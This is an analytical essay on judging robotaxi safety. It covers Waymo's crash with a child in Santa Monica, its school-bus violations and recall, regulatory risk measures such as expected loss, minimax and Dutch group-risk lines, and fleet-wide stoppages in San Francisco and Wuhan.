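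On simulated streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, in daylight and good weather, Autoware crashed 3,010 times per million miles, or about once every 330 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. In a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, it passed six. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, and collided in 71% of cases when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. When another car cut in ahead, Autoware never crashed, but it overreacted about four times out of five.

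The researchers note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and a simulation can't show how either would perform on real roads. But both are automated driving systems under regulators' definition, and their results were very different. A regulator who approved another company's cars based on Waymo's record would have no evidence about how those cars drive.

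## A child struck in Santa Monica: judging single crashes and groups at risk

In Waymo's published figures, a crash that slightly injures a child counts as one injury crash and barely changes the rate. Regulators and the public also judge such crashes individually. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The company responded that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder.

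### The collision on 24th Street

The fullest official account so far is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, released in March 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the street behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV.

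The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit the child near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require a trip to hospital. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records include one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

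Waymo reported an impact speed of under 6 miles per hour in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which describes a young pedestrian who "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV". Waymo did not mention the school.

The school is central to the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the case five days after the crash, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" at drop-off time and kept to the speed limits. The limit at the point of impact was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in that zone. By September, the NTSB had not named a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

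### How the modelled driver works

Waymo says that its "peer-reviewed model" of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. The company did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, explain how this simulated driver works:

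1. The simulated driver takes over the Waymo car's own position and speed at the moment when a conflict begins.
2. An analyst marks when the first surprising evidence appears, such as a child emerging from behind an SUV, and when the need to act has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. The model calculates the driver's response time as a + b × ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers estimated a and b from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. The faster a danger becomes obvious, the sooner the driver responds.
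4. The driver brakes, reaching a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared after 0.28 seconds.
5. The simulation tries braking alone, braking with a swerve to the left and braking with a swerve to the right. It rules out swerves that leave the road or hit something fixed, and keeps the best result.
6. If there is still a collision, a separate formula estimates the chance of serious injury from the impact.

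If the Waymo in Santa Monica braked as hard as the simulated driver, it would need about four metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the simulated driver would need about two to slow from 17 to 14. The whole difference in impact speed would then come from the Waymo starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the difference matters because a car carries more than five times as much energy at 14 miles per hour as it does at 6.

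NIEON is a demanding test of reflexes because real drivers sometimes look away from the road and have to guess which way to swerve. In 16 emergencies from Waymo's simulation of the fatal crashes in Chandler, the NIEON model avoided 10 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

### Would a careful driver have slowed earlier?

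The comparison depends heavily on the first step, because a simulated driver who is given the Waymo's speed can't show whether a person would have approached more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model leaves out skills such as "managing occlusions", which includes slowing down where something blocks the view. In one of the Chandler crashes, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The simulated driver was given the Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and had a higher risk of serious injury than the real driver.

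Their results also suggest that early caution matters more than reflexes. Of 36 Chandler crashes that the responding driver could potentially have avoided, Waymo's software prevented 20 without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 by braking hard or swerving.

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child was visible. Children often run out between stopped cars at school drop-off, and a driver who sees the queue should expect it. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, calls on Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

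The published speeds are enough for a rough test of his argument. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. The distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour would therefore have been enough to stop it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles per hour.

If the car had still been doing 15, the limit it had just left behind, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped just short of her. The simulated driver starts braking later and would have had to approach at about

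√(17² − 14²) ≈ 10 miles per hour,

or somewhat faster, since a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes come on. A person with ordinary reflexes who had slowed to 10 would have missed her entirely. Over a block of 100 metres, this caution costs about nine seconds.

This doesn't prove that a careful driver would have chosen 10 or 15. The Waymo was already 8 miles per hour below the limit, so it doesn't fit Koopman's description of a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". He wrote about a week after the crash, before the NTSB had published the speeds and limits. The car may have slowed because of the children, or it may still have been gathering speed after its turn. Recordings of how fast attentive people drive past that queue at 8:30 in the morning would settle what the human benchmark should be. Without them, Waymo has good support for its claim about braking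 but very little for any claim that a careful driver would have done worse overall.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo was already under investigation for how its cars behaved around schoolchildren. In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

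Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most cars in September changed how the software predicts what others will do, and some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass buses illegally, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

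Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. The Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case, a car drove past "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

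A violation in January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

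In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

Nobody has shown publicly how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around school buses. Waymo says its cars are better, while Koopman says the available data suggest they may be ten times worse. Settling the dispute would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that the human rate is poor.

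Citations per mile are a misleading measure here. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, so 12 citations in seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles, or a century of driving for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. But all those cars ran the same software, so a licensing authority that treated them as one driver would see 12 citations in seven weeks. And since none of the violations injured anyone, they don't appear in the injury rates that Waymo publishes.

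### The case against a single average

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that a fleet must meet several conditions, one of which is positive risk balance. He borrows this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the term "satisficing" for setting a threshold for each thing that matters and accepting any design that meets them all. Koopman's conditions require a fleet to avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, to avoid substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group of road users, and to do nothing that could make a human driver lose their licence. A very low death rate can't make up for failing one of these conditions.

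Koopman has developed the legal side of the argument with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. They argue that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. A motorist who negligently runs over a child can't escape liability by pointing to twenty years of careful driving, and they think a company shouldn't escape it by pointing to its fleet's average safety record.

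In one thought experiment, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this, and he is probably right, but that doesn't show the public would be justified. His second example makes a better moral argument. In it, robotaxi passengers never die, while pedestrian deaths triple from 7,522, the American figure for 2022, to about 22,600. Total deaths fall by more than 40%, but the people who die are largely those who cannot afford the rides.

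Waymo's own tests already guard against some of this. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company compares new software with NIEON, the simulated driver, in groups of similar situations. The software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group, and also in the totals for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Better results with other cars therefore can't offset worse ones with pedestrians, for whom NIEON also reacts faster. A collision with a pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child. But the two totals do not separate children from adults, and the tests start once a conflict has begun, so they would not catch a car that approaches a school too fast.

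Judging each crash against a reasonable driver can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* applies this standard to a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then pulled away with her trapped underneath. An inattentive person might also have failed to stop in time, but no reasonable person would have driven on afterwards.

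The test also has weaknesses, several of which Koopman names. People judge with hindsight and overrate their own driving, and the test gives a company no credit for the crashes it prevents. A fleet that made one mistake no human would make in a billion miles would fail the test for that crash, however many lives it had saved. Because the test judges each crash separately, it is a good rule for deciding who pays after one. A rule for deciding whether a fleet may operate should tolerate some failures, because human drivers are negligent every day and we still allow people to drive.

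### A fleet that halves deaths but kills more children

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, including five children. A robotaxi fleet that replaced those drivers would kill 50 people a year, including ten children.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The same numbers lead to different decisions under different rules.

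| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Total deaths fall by half |
| Absolute target of 40 deaths | Fail | The fleet causes 50 |
| No shift of risk to a vulnerable group | Fail | Child deaths double |
| Reasonable driver, crash by crash | Depends | Fails wherever a careful driver would have avoided the death |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends | Fails if the child deaths share a defect that the maker could remove |

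This fleet would probably also fail the draft British principles, which rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. The fleet prevents 55 deaths among everyone else and adds five among children, so a single total that gave extra weight to children would rule it out only if one child's death counted for more than 11 others. Koopman objects to such weights because they let one group's gains offset another group's losses.

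A regulator would also have to check that the increase was real. If the true rate were still five child deaths a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3% of years. A regulator who checked ten groups that each averaged five deaths a year, such as cyclists or people over 80, would see at least one apparent doubling in more than a quarter of years. To protect every group, a regulator therefore needs several years of data, or evidence of a common cause, before fairly condemning a fleet.

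The obvious reply is that refusing the fleet would lead to 50 more deaths a year, because it would spare five children but let 55 other people die. Koopman notes that some supporters of the technology go further and accuse anyone who slows it down of effectively killing people. Another reply is that children grow up. If the fleet's death rates at each age stayed the same, a child born in the region would face more danger until adulthood but much less afterwards, and their lifetime risk of dying on the road would be about half what it is with human drivers. This argument doesn't apply to groups that people never leave, such as those too poor to ride.

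The reply is that the regulator seldom has to choose between the fleet as it is and no fleet. If the extra child deaths come from a defect that the company can fix, nobody has to accept them to get the fleet's other benefits. Suppose six of the ten children die near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, along with two other people. Suppose also that human drivers would kill one child and four other people in those places and hours. Keeping the robotaxis away from schools at those times would bring child deaths back to five and total deaths down to 47, three fewer than under unrestricted approval.

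This works so well because the restriction has almost no downside. If the only remedy were to keep the whole fleet off the road for three months while engineers rewrote the software, the delay would result in a net loss of about 12 lives, whereas running the faulty fleet for those months would kill one or two more children than human drivers would. Koopman accepts that kind of loss in principle. He would begin with a fleet that meets every condition, even if it saves somewhat fewer lives, and improve the total later. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to agree.

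Calling a defect fixable also assumes that the fix will work. Waymo found the cause of its school-bus violations within weeks and updated every car, but most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened afterwards. If a regulator approved the fleet in the example on the promise of a repair, it could keep the cars away from schools at those hours until the company had counted their encounters with children there and shown that the repair had worked.

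## One fleet judged by expected loss and by maximum loss

The robotaxis in the last example killed people in separate crashes, so their total would not vary much from year to year. But cars that share software can also have common-cause failures, such as a fault that strikes the whole national fleet on the same morning.

Suppose human drivers in a country cause 60 deaths a year in separate crashes, and an automated fleet replacing them all would cause 12. The fleet would also have a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people through a fault shared by its vehicles. Whether the fleet is safer than the drivers depends on how a regulator weighs ordinary years against the small chance of a disastrous one.

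### Three measures of the same risk

Expected loss is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability:

E(L) = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

For the fleet, this gives

0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 1,012 = 22 deaths a year,

compared with 60 for human drivers. On average, the fleet saves 38 lives a year. But no year is likely to look like that average. In 99 years out of 100, the fleet kills about 12 people, and in the other it kills more than a thousand.

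Maximum loss is the largest loss a system could cause, whatever its probability. It is 1,012 deaths a year for the fleet. Human drivers have no sharp maximum, but if their crashes are independent, chance alone would push the yearly total above 85 only about once in a thousand years. The minimax rule tells a regulator to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(i, s) is the loss from option i when s happens, the regulator picks the option with the smallest value of

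max L(i, s), taken over every possible s.

This rule favours the human drivers.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If α is the share of cases counted, then

CVaR = (expected loss contributed by the worst share α) / α.

For simplicity, hold the deaths in separate crashes at exactly 60 and 12 a year. The worst 5% of the fleet's years then consist of the 1% with the shared fault and another 4% of ordinary years:

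(0.01 × 1,012 + 0.04 × 12) / 0.05 = 212 deaths.

For any α of at least 1%, the formula simplifies to 12 + 10/α. It equals the maximum loss when α is 1% and the expected loss when α is 100%.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 60 | 22 |
| Average of the worst 25% of years | 60 | 52 |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | 60 | 212 |
| Maximum loss | 60 | 1,012 |

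The fleet does better if the regulator averages losses over more than about the worst fifth of years, and worse otherwise. CVaR takes probability into account, but someone still has to choose α, the share of worst years to include, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 5% to 25%.

### The probability that decides the case

Even a regulator who cares only about expected loss needs to know how likely the shared fault is. If its yearly chance is p, the fleet and the human drivers are equally safe when

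12 + 1,000p = 60, so p = 4.8%.

At 1%, the fleet is well below this break-even chance, but nobody could measure the 1% in time to use it. A fleet with a 4.8% annual chance of disaster would still have a 61% chance of avoiding one in its first ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 4.8% would take about 61 years without a shared failure, and the fleet's software would change hundreds of times in that time.

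Separate crashes are much easier to measure. If a fleet caused 12 deaths a year where human drivers would cause 60, a year or two of crash records would clearly show the difference. Those records would reveal almost nothing about the 1% chance of a fleet-wide failure, which contributes nearly half of the expected loss. Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan have stopped all at once, so one cause can disable many cars, but those stoppages don't give a rate for deadly failures.

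### The Dutch limit on accidents with many deaths

Dutch regulators have a rule that takes account of both probability and the size of a disaster. It concerns "group risk", the yearly chance that an accident with hazardous substances kills ten or more people in the surroundings. Engineers draw a curve showing how often accidents kill at least n people, which they call F(n), and compare it with a line:

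F(n) ≤ C / n²

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives C as 0.001 a year for an industrial site. Because the formula uses n², an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This makes the rule stricter about one large accident than about many small ones, whereas a formula with n would treat them equally.

| Deaths in one accident | Industrial site, per year | Transport route, per kilometre per year |
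|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |

These figures were never binding in Dutch law, though they are often called limits. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on hazardous sites, required an authority granting a permit to compare the site's group risk with the three figures in the left-hand column and publish the comparison with its reasons. The authority also had to describe how the risk could be reduced and how people nearby could get to safety. The decree did set a binding limit on the risk to individuals. At a new site, the chance of death for someone who stayed permanently at the location of a house or school could not exceed one in a million a year.

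A new planning system replaced the decree in January 2024. Authorities must still take into account the chance that ten or more people die, according to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026) by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, which maintains the official calculation method. The old figures are still used as a reference. The province of South Holland, for example, applies them to provincial permits under its *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023). If a site exceeds the line, the province has the risk recalculated, first without the workers at neighbouring hazardous sites and then with extra safety measures. If the result is still too high, the provincial executive decides whether to accept it.

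If the Dutch figures were applied directly to the example, the fleet would fail. The figures allow an accident with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years, and the fleet's 1% annual risk is ten million times higher. The 60 deaths that human drivers cause would not count, because no single crash kills ten people.

### From one site to a national fleet

The comparison is unfair because the Dutch line applies to one site among many. TU Delft shows how a limit for one site can follow from a national limit. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed that, for any activity in the whole country,

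E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which is large when deaths come in rare disasters. The committee set k, the degree of aversion to disasters, at 3. The factor β depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. It is 0.01 for living near a factory, 1 for driving a car and 100 for mountain climbing.

Dividing the national allowance among a number of independent sites, Nₐ, gives

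C = (100β / (k√Nₐ))².

With β at 0.03 and Nₐ at 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the Dutch value. A national fleet is more like a single site, so Nₐ is 1 and C rises to 1. The fleet's β is also debatable, because the risk is voluntary for passengers but not for pedestrians.

| Case | Yearly chance of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Permitted for one of 1,000 industrial sites | 1 in a billion |
| Permitted for one national fleet, same β | 1 in a million |
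| Permitted for one national fleet, β for driving | About 1 in 900 |
| Fleet in the example | 1 in 100 |
| Break-even by expected loss | About 1 in 21 |

The permitted chance varies by a factor of a million, depending on the number of sites and the value of β, but the fleet fails under every version. The national formula can also cover all the deaths in the example, including those in separate crashes. With β for driving, the limit is 100. Human drivers score 60 + 3 × 7.7, or about 83, and pass. The fleet scores 22 + 3 × 99.6, or about 321, and fails. To match the human drivers' score, the fleet's yearly chance of a shared fault would have to fall to about 0.05%, roughly a ninetieth of the chance at which it breaks even with them on expected loss.

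This national limit also depends on human behaviour. The committee derived it from accident statistics, assuming that they reflect what society accepts, and a β of 1 corresponds to the yearly risk of a young man dying in traffic. The formula takes its baseline partly from existing road deaths and adds an aversion to disasters.

The Dutch line also does not account for harm that a new system prevents. A chemical plant usually adds a danger to its surroundings, while the fleet replaces drivers who kill 60 people a year. The line covers only people who are not directly involved in the activity, so it would leave out the fleet's passengers. The fleet would still exceed the limit, because even if only 100 of the 1,000 victims were outsiders, the permitted chance would be one in ten million a year.

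A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one accident. If a shared fault kills 1,000 people in hundreds of separate collisions, each collision falls below the threshold of ten deaths. Licensing the fleet city by city would create a similar loophole. A disaster spread evenly over 20 cities would kill 50 people in each, and the line permits an accident with 50 deaths 400 times as often as one with 1,000. Every city could approve its part of a fleet that the country as a whole would reject.

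Dutch planners already have trouble with the unit of measurement. They count the people along a kilometre of railway or pipeline on either side of a building plan. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (den Breejen, 2025), a safety consultant calculates that this area covers about 52 hectares beside a transport route, while many plans cover only one or two. An existing building 500 metres along the route can therefore determine whether a new one needs fire protection.

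The Dutch calculation relies on data that don't exist for driving software. RIVM explains that the rules prescribe the failure rates, the accident scenarios and the computer program. The authorities standardised the method because consultants used to get different results for the same kind of risk. Nobody has a comparable table of how often a software release disables a fleet. The method also leaves out sabotage, whose likelihood is hard to estimate and changes from year to year. Sabotage could be a major danger for connected cars.

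### Inconsistent verdicts

A more general objection applies to every limit of this kind. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997), two statisticians argue that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, summarise the mathematics. A system passes if its curve is below the line everywhere, so only the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most, affects the verdict. The measure of how bad a system is becomes

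v = max F(n) / C(n), taken over every n,

where C(n) is the height of the line at n deaths. Choosing the system with the smallest v is a form of minimax. It uses probabilities, unlike the simple version, but it ignores everything except the worst point on the curve.

In the worked example, the fleet exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of ten million at 1,000 deaths. Suppose a rival fleet has a slightly lower chance of the same disaster, 0.9% a year, but also a 50% chance each year of a smaller failure that kills 100 people. Its worst point is nine million times above the line, so by this measure it is the better fleet. Its expected loss is

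12 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.009 × 1,000 = 71 deaths a year,

more than three times that of the first fleet and higher than that of human drivers.

The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. Evans and Høj take one system that kills ten people once in ten years, and another that kills 100 people once in 100 years. They use the line 1/n, which is neutral towards disasters. Each system just touches the line, so each has a v of exactly 1. If a regulator judges them together and doubles the allowance to 2/n, the result should again be exactly 1. But accidents with ten or more deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, which gives

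v = 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55.

Together, the two systems appear to have room for much more risk, although neither has changed. A company could exploit this by choosing which operations to submit together.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm after giving each accident a weight for its severity. A regulator who thinks large disasters are especially bad can give them a larger weight. If each death in the shared failure counts w times as much as a death in a separate crash, the fleet and the human drivers are equal when

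12 + 10w = 60, so w = 4.8.

Someone who accepts the 1% and still prefers human drivers must therefore believe that 1,000 deaths at once are at least 4.8 times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. That is a strong claim, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it. The slope of a line on a graph contains the same judgement, but there it is harder to notice. This matters less under Dutch law, which lets an authority exceed the line if it gives reasons, but it would be a serious defect in a rule that automatically approved or rejected fleets.

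### The case against worst-case reasoning

Minimax does not account for how likely the worst outcome is. If the shared fault had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring each year, the fleet would be expected to kill about 12 people a year, compared with 60 without it, but it would still fail the minimax test. Rejecting the fleet would mean about 48 more deaths a year to avoid a disaster that would almost certainly never happen.

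Comparing maximum losses requires someone to decide which events are too unlikely to include, because people can imagine a terrible worst case for any technology. Modern human-driven cars also share brake software, and many receive updates over the internet. A regulator who counted a simultaneous brake failure would no longer put the human drivers' maximum loss at 60.

That decision can be arbitrary, as Dutch practice shows. The new planning system relies more on "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. To map these, the official method includes any effect with a probability of at least 10⁻²⁰ a year. RIVM calls this cutoff arbitrary and says it could equally have been 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵. The cutoff is only meant to include every scenario in the file.

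Ignoring probability also removes a reason to make accidents less likely. One test for buildings near pipelines considers only whether the heat of a burning leak could set them alight. Den Breejen points out that measures the operator takes at the pipeline itself don't change the result. Similarly, a robotaxi company's result under minimax would not improve if it made a fault shared by its cars a thousand times rarer.

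Looking at effects has practical advantages. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), by LPVL, a national platform of Dutch safety specialists, reports that neither officials nor citizens found the old curves easy to relate to. The explanatory note to a draft decree, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), adds that planners can now consider measures that had no effect on the calculated risk, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the danger. For a robotaxi fleet, the equivalent would be planning how ambulances get past hundreds of stopped cars, which is worth doing whether the chance of needing the plan is 1% or 0.01%.

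### The case against relying on the average

The expected loss is 22 deaths a year whether the 1% chance of a shared fault comes from long experience or from a guess. Suppose one regulator knows that the chance is 1%. Another is 90% confident that it is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. Both calculate an average chance of 1% and an expected loss of 22. But the second regulator sees a 10% chance that the fleet will cause an average of 103 deaths a year, far more than human drivers cause. That regulator has good reason to find out more before letting the fleet replace all human drivers.

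The case for caution is stronger under deep uncertainty, when nobody can defend even a rough probability. The company that wants approval is likely to supply the estimate, and an estimate five times too low would reverse the verdict. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX similarly depended on an assumption about pilots that nobody had properly tested.

Supporters of precaution also stress that a disaster can't be undone, but the same is true of the 48 deaths a year in separate crashes while a country waits. After 21 years without the fleet, those deaths would exceed the toll of the disaster. Irreversibility is a stronger reason for caution about depending on the fleet. If people have sold their cars and forgotten how to drive, a country that discovers a dangerous fault can't quickly return to human drivers.

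A thousand deaths in one morning may also do more harm than the same number spread over years. Hospitals that can treat a few crash victims a day would be overwhelmed, and people with treatable injuries would die. Provincie Zuid-Holland says its reference line is meant to prevent social disruption. Such harm justifies a weight above 1 for deaths in a disaster, but not necessarily one as high as 4.8.

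These arguments support limiting how much harm one fault can do while engineers learn how likely that fault is, but they don't support refusing the fleet forever, as minimax would require.

### Limiting how many cars can fail at once

The simplest way to limit a fleet's total harm is to cap its size. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical defect that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing somebody. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the defect kills one person in a century on average. If it sells ten million, the defect kills an average of 100 people a year, although no individual car is more dangerous.

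In the worked example, we assume that deaths from a shared fault are proportional to the fleet's share of driving, and that the probability of that fault stays at 1% as the share changes. Human drivers do the rest of the driving.

| Fleet's share of driving | Expected deaths a year | Deaths in a year with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | None possible |
| 10% | 56 | 155 |
| 50% | 41 | 536 |
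| 100% | 22 | 1,012 |

A cap of 10% reduces the maximum loss by about 85%, but it leads to 34 more expected deaths a year than the full fleet would. This trade-off may be acceptable for a year or two while the company looks for shared faults, but it becomes harder to justify the longer the cap lasts. A small fleet also provides less evidence about faults that appear only at large scale, such as an overloaded data centre.

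Using two suppliers would limit the loss from a single fault without reducing the number of automated cars. If each supplied half of the fleet and had its own 1% chance of a shared fault, the expected loss would still be 22. But one supplier's fault would kill 500 people instead of 1,000, and the chance of both failing in the same year would be only 0.01%. That last figure assumes that the two systems fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives reason to doubt. The two suppliers may also rent the same mobile network.

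Staged updates cost much less than a fleet cap. Suppose the whole 1% comes from faulty software releases, and the company installs each release on 5% of its cars for two weeks before sending it to the rest. Suppose also that four out of five dangerous faults reveal themselves in those two weeks, and that the company then stops the rollout. These faults kill at most 50 people. The fleet's expected loss becomes

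12 + 0.008 × 50 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 14.4 deaths a year,

down from 22. If the year's updates would together have prevented two deaths a year, holding each one back for two weeks costs less than a tenth of a life. Staging therefore improves both the expected loss and the loss from most faulty releases.

The trial does not lower the maximum loss from a fault that stays hidden while it runs. A program that fails on a particular date, or only when the network goes down during a storm, could pass the trial and still kill 1,000 people later. Keeping an older release on half of the cars would limit the damage from faults in newly written code, but not from faults in code that both releases share.

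A trial can also be too short to reveal a fault. Two weeks on a few cars might have missed the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations, especially during a school holiday. A company also can't stage every update, because a repair for a dangerous fault should reach all cars as soon as possible. But if the company keeps a fast route for emergencies, a bad repair or an attacker's code could reach the whole fleet that way in a day.

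## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at once in San Francisco and Wuhan

In the last example, a hypothetical fault killed 1,000 people. Real robotaxi fleets have already had many cars fail at once, though no deaths have been reported so far. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Filings by Waymo and San Francisco explain most of the first failure, but nobody has published a cause for the second.

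### The blackout in San Francisco

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But when the software's confidence is low, the car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits until somebody answers. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it.

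Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power. The company saw no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

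In those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Ordinary congestion caused some of them. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to retrieve the car, and city officials counted more than 60 cars that people moved by hand, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

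Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout had also knocked out cellular networks, and that several experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. In its filing, Waymo mentions no network failure and attributes the stops to the backlog of requests.

A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need a minute per request, so they can answer ten a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait, but if 15 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes for an assistant. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds that a company can make such delays much worse by sorting requests badly. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars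 first.

### Ambulances and fire engines

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire department and emergency dispatchers, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

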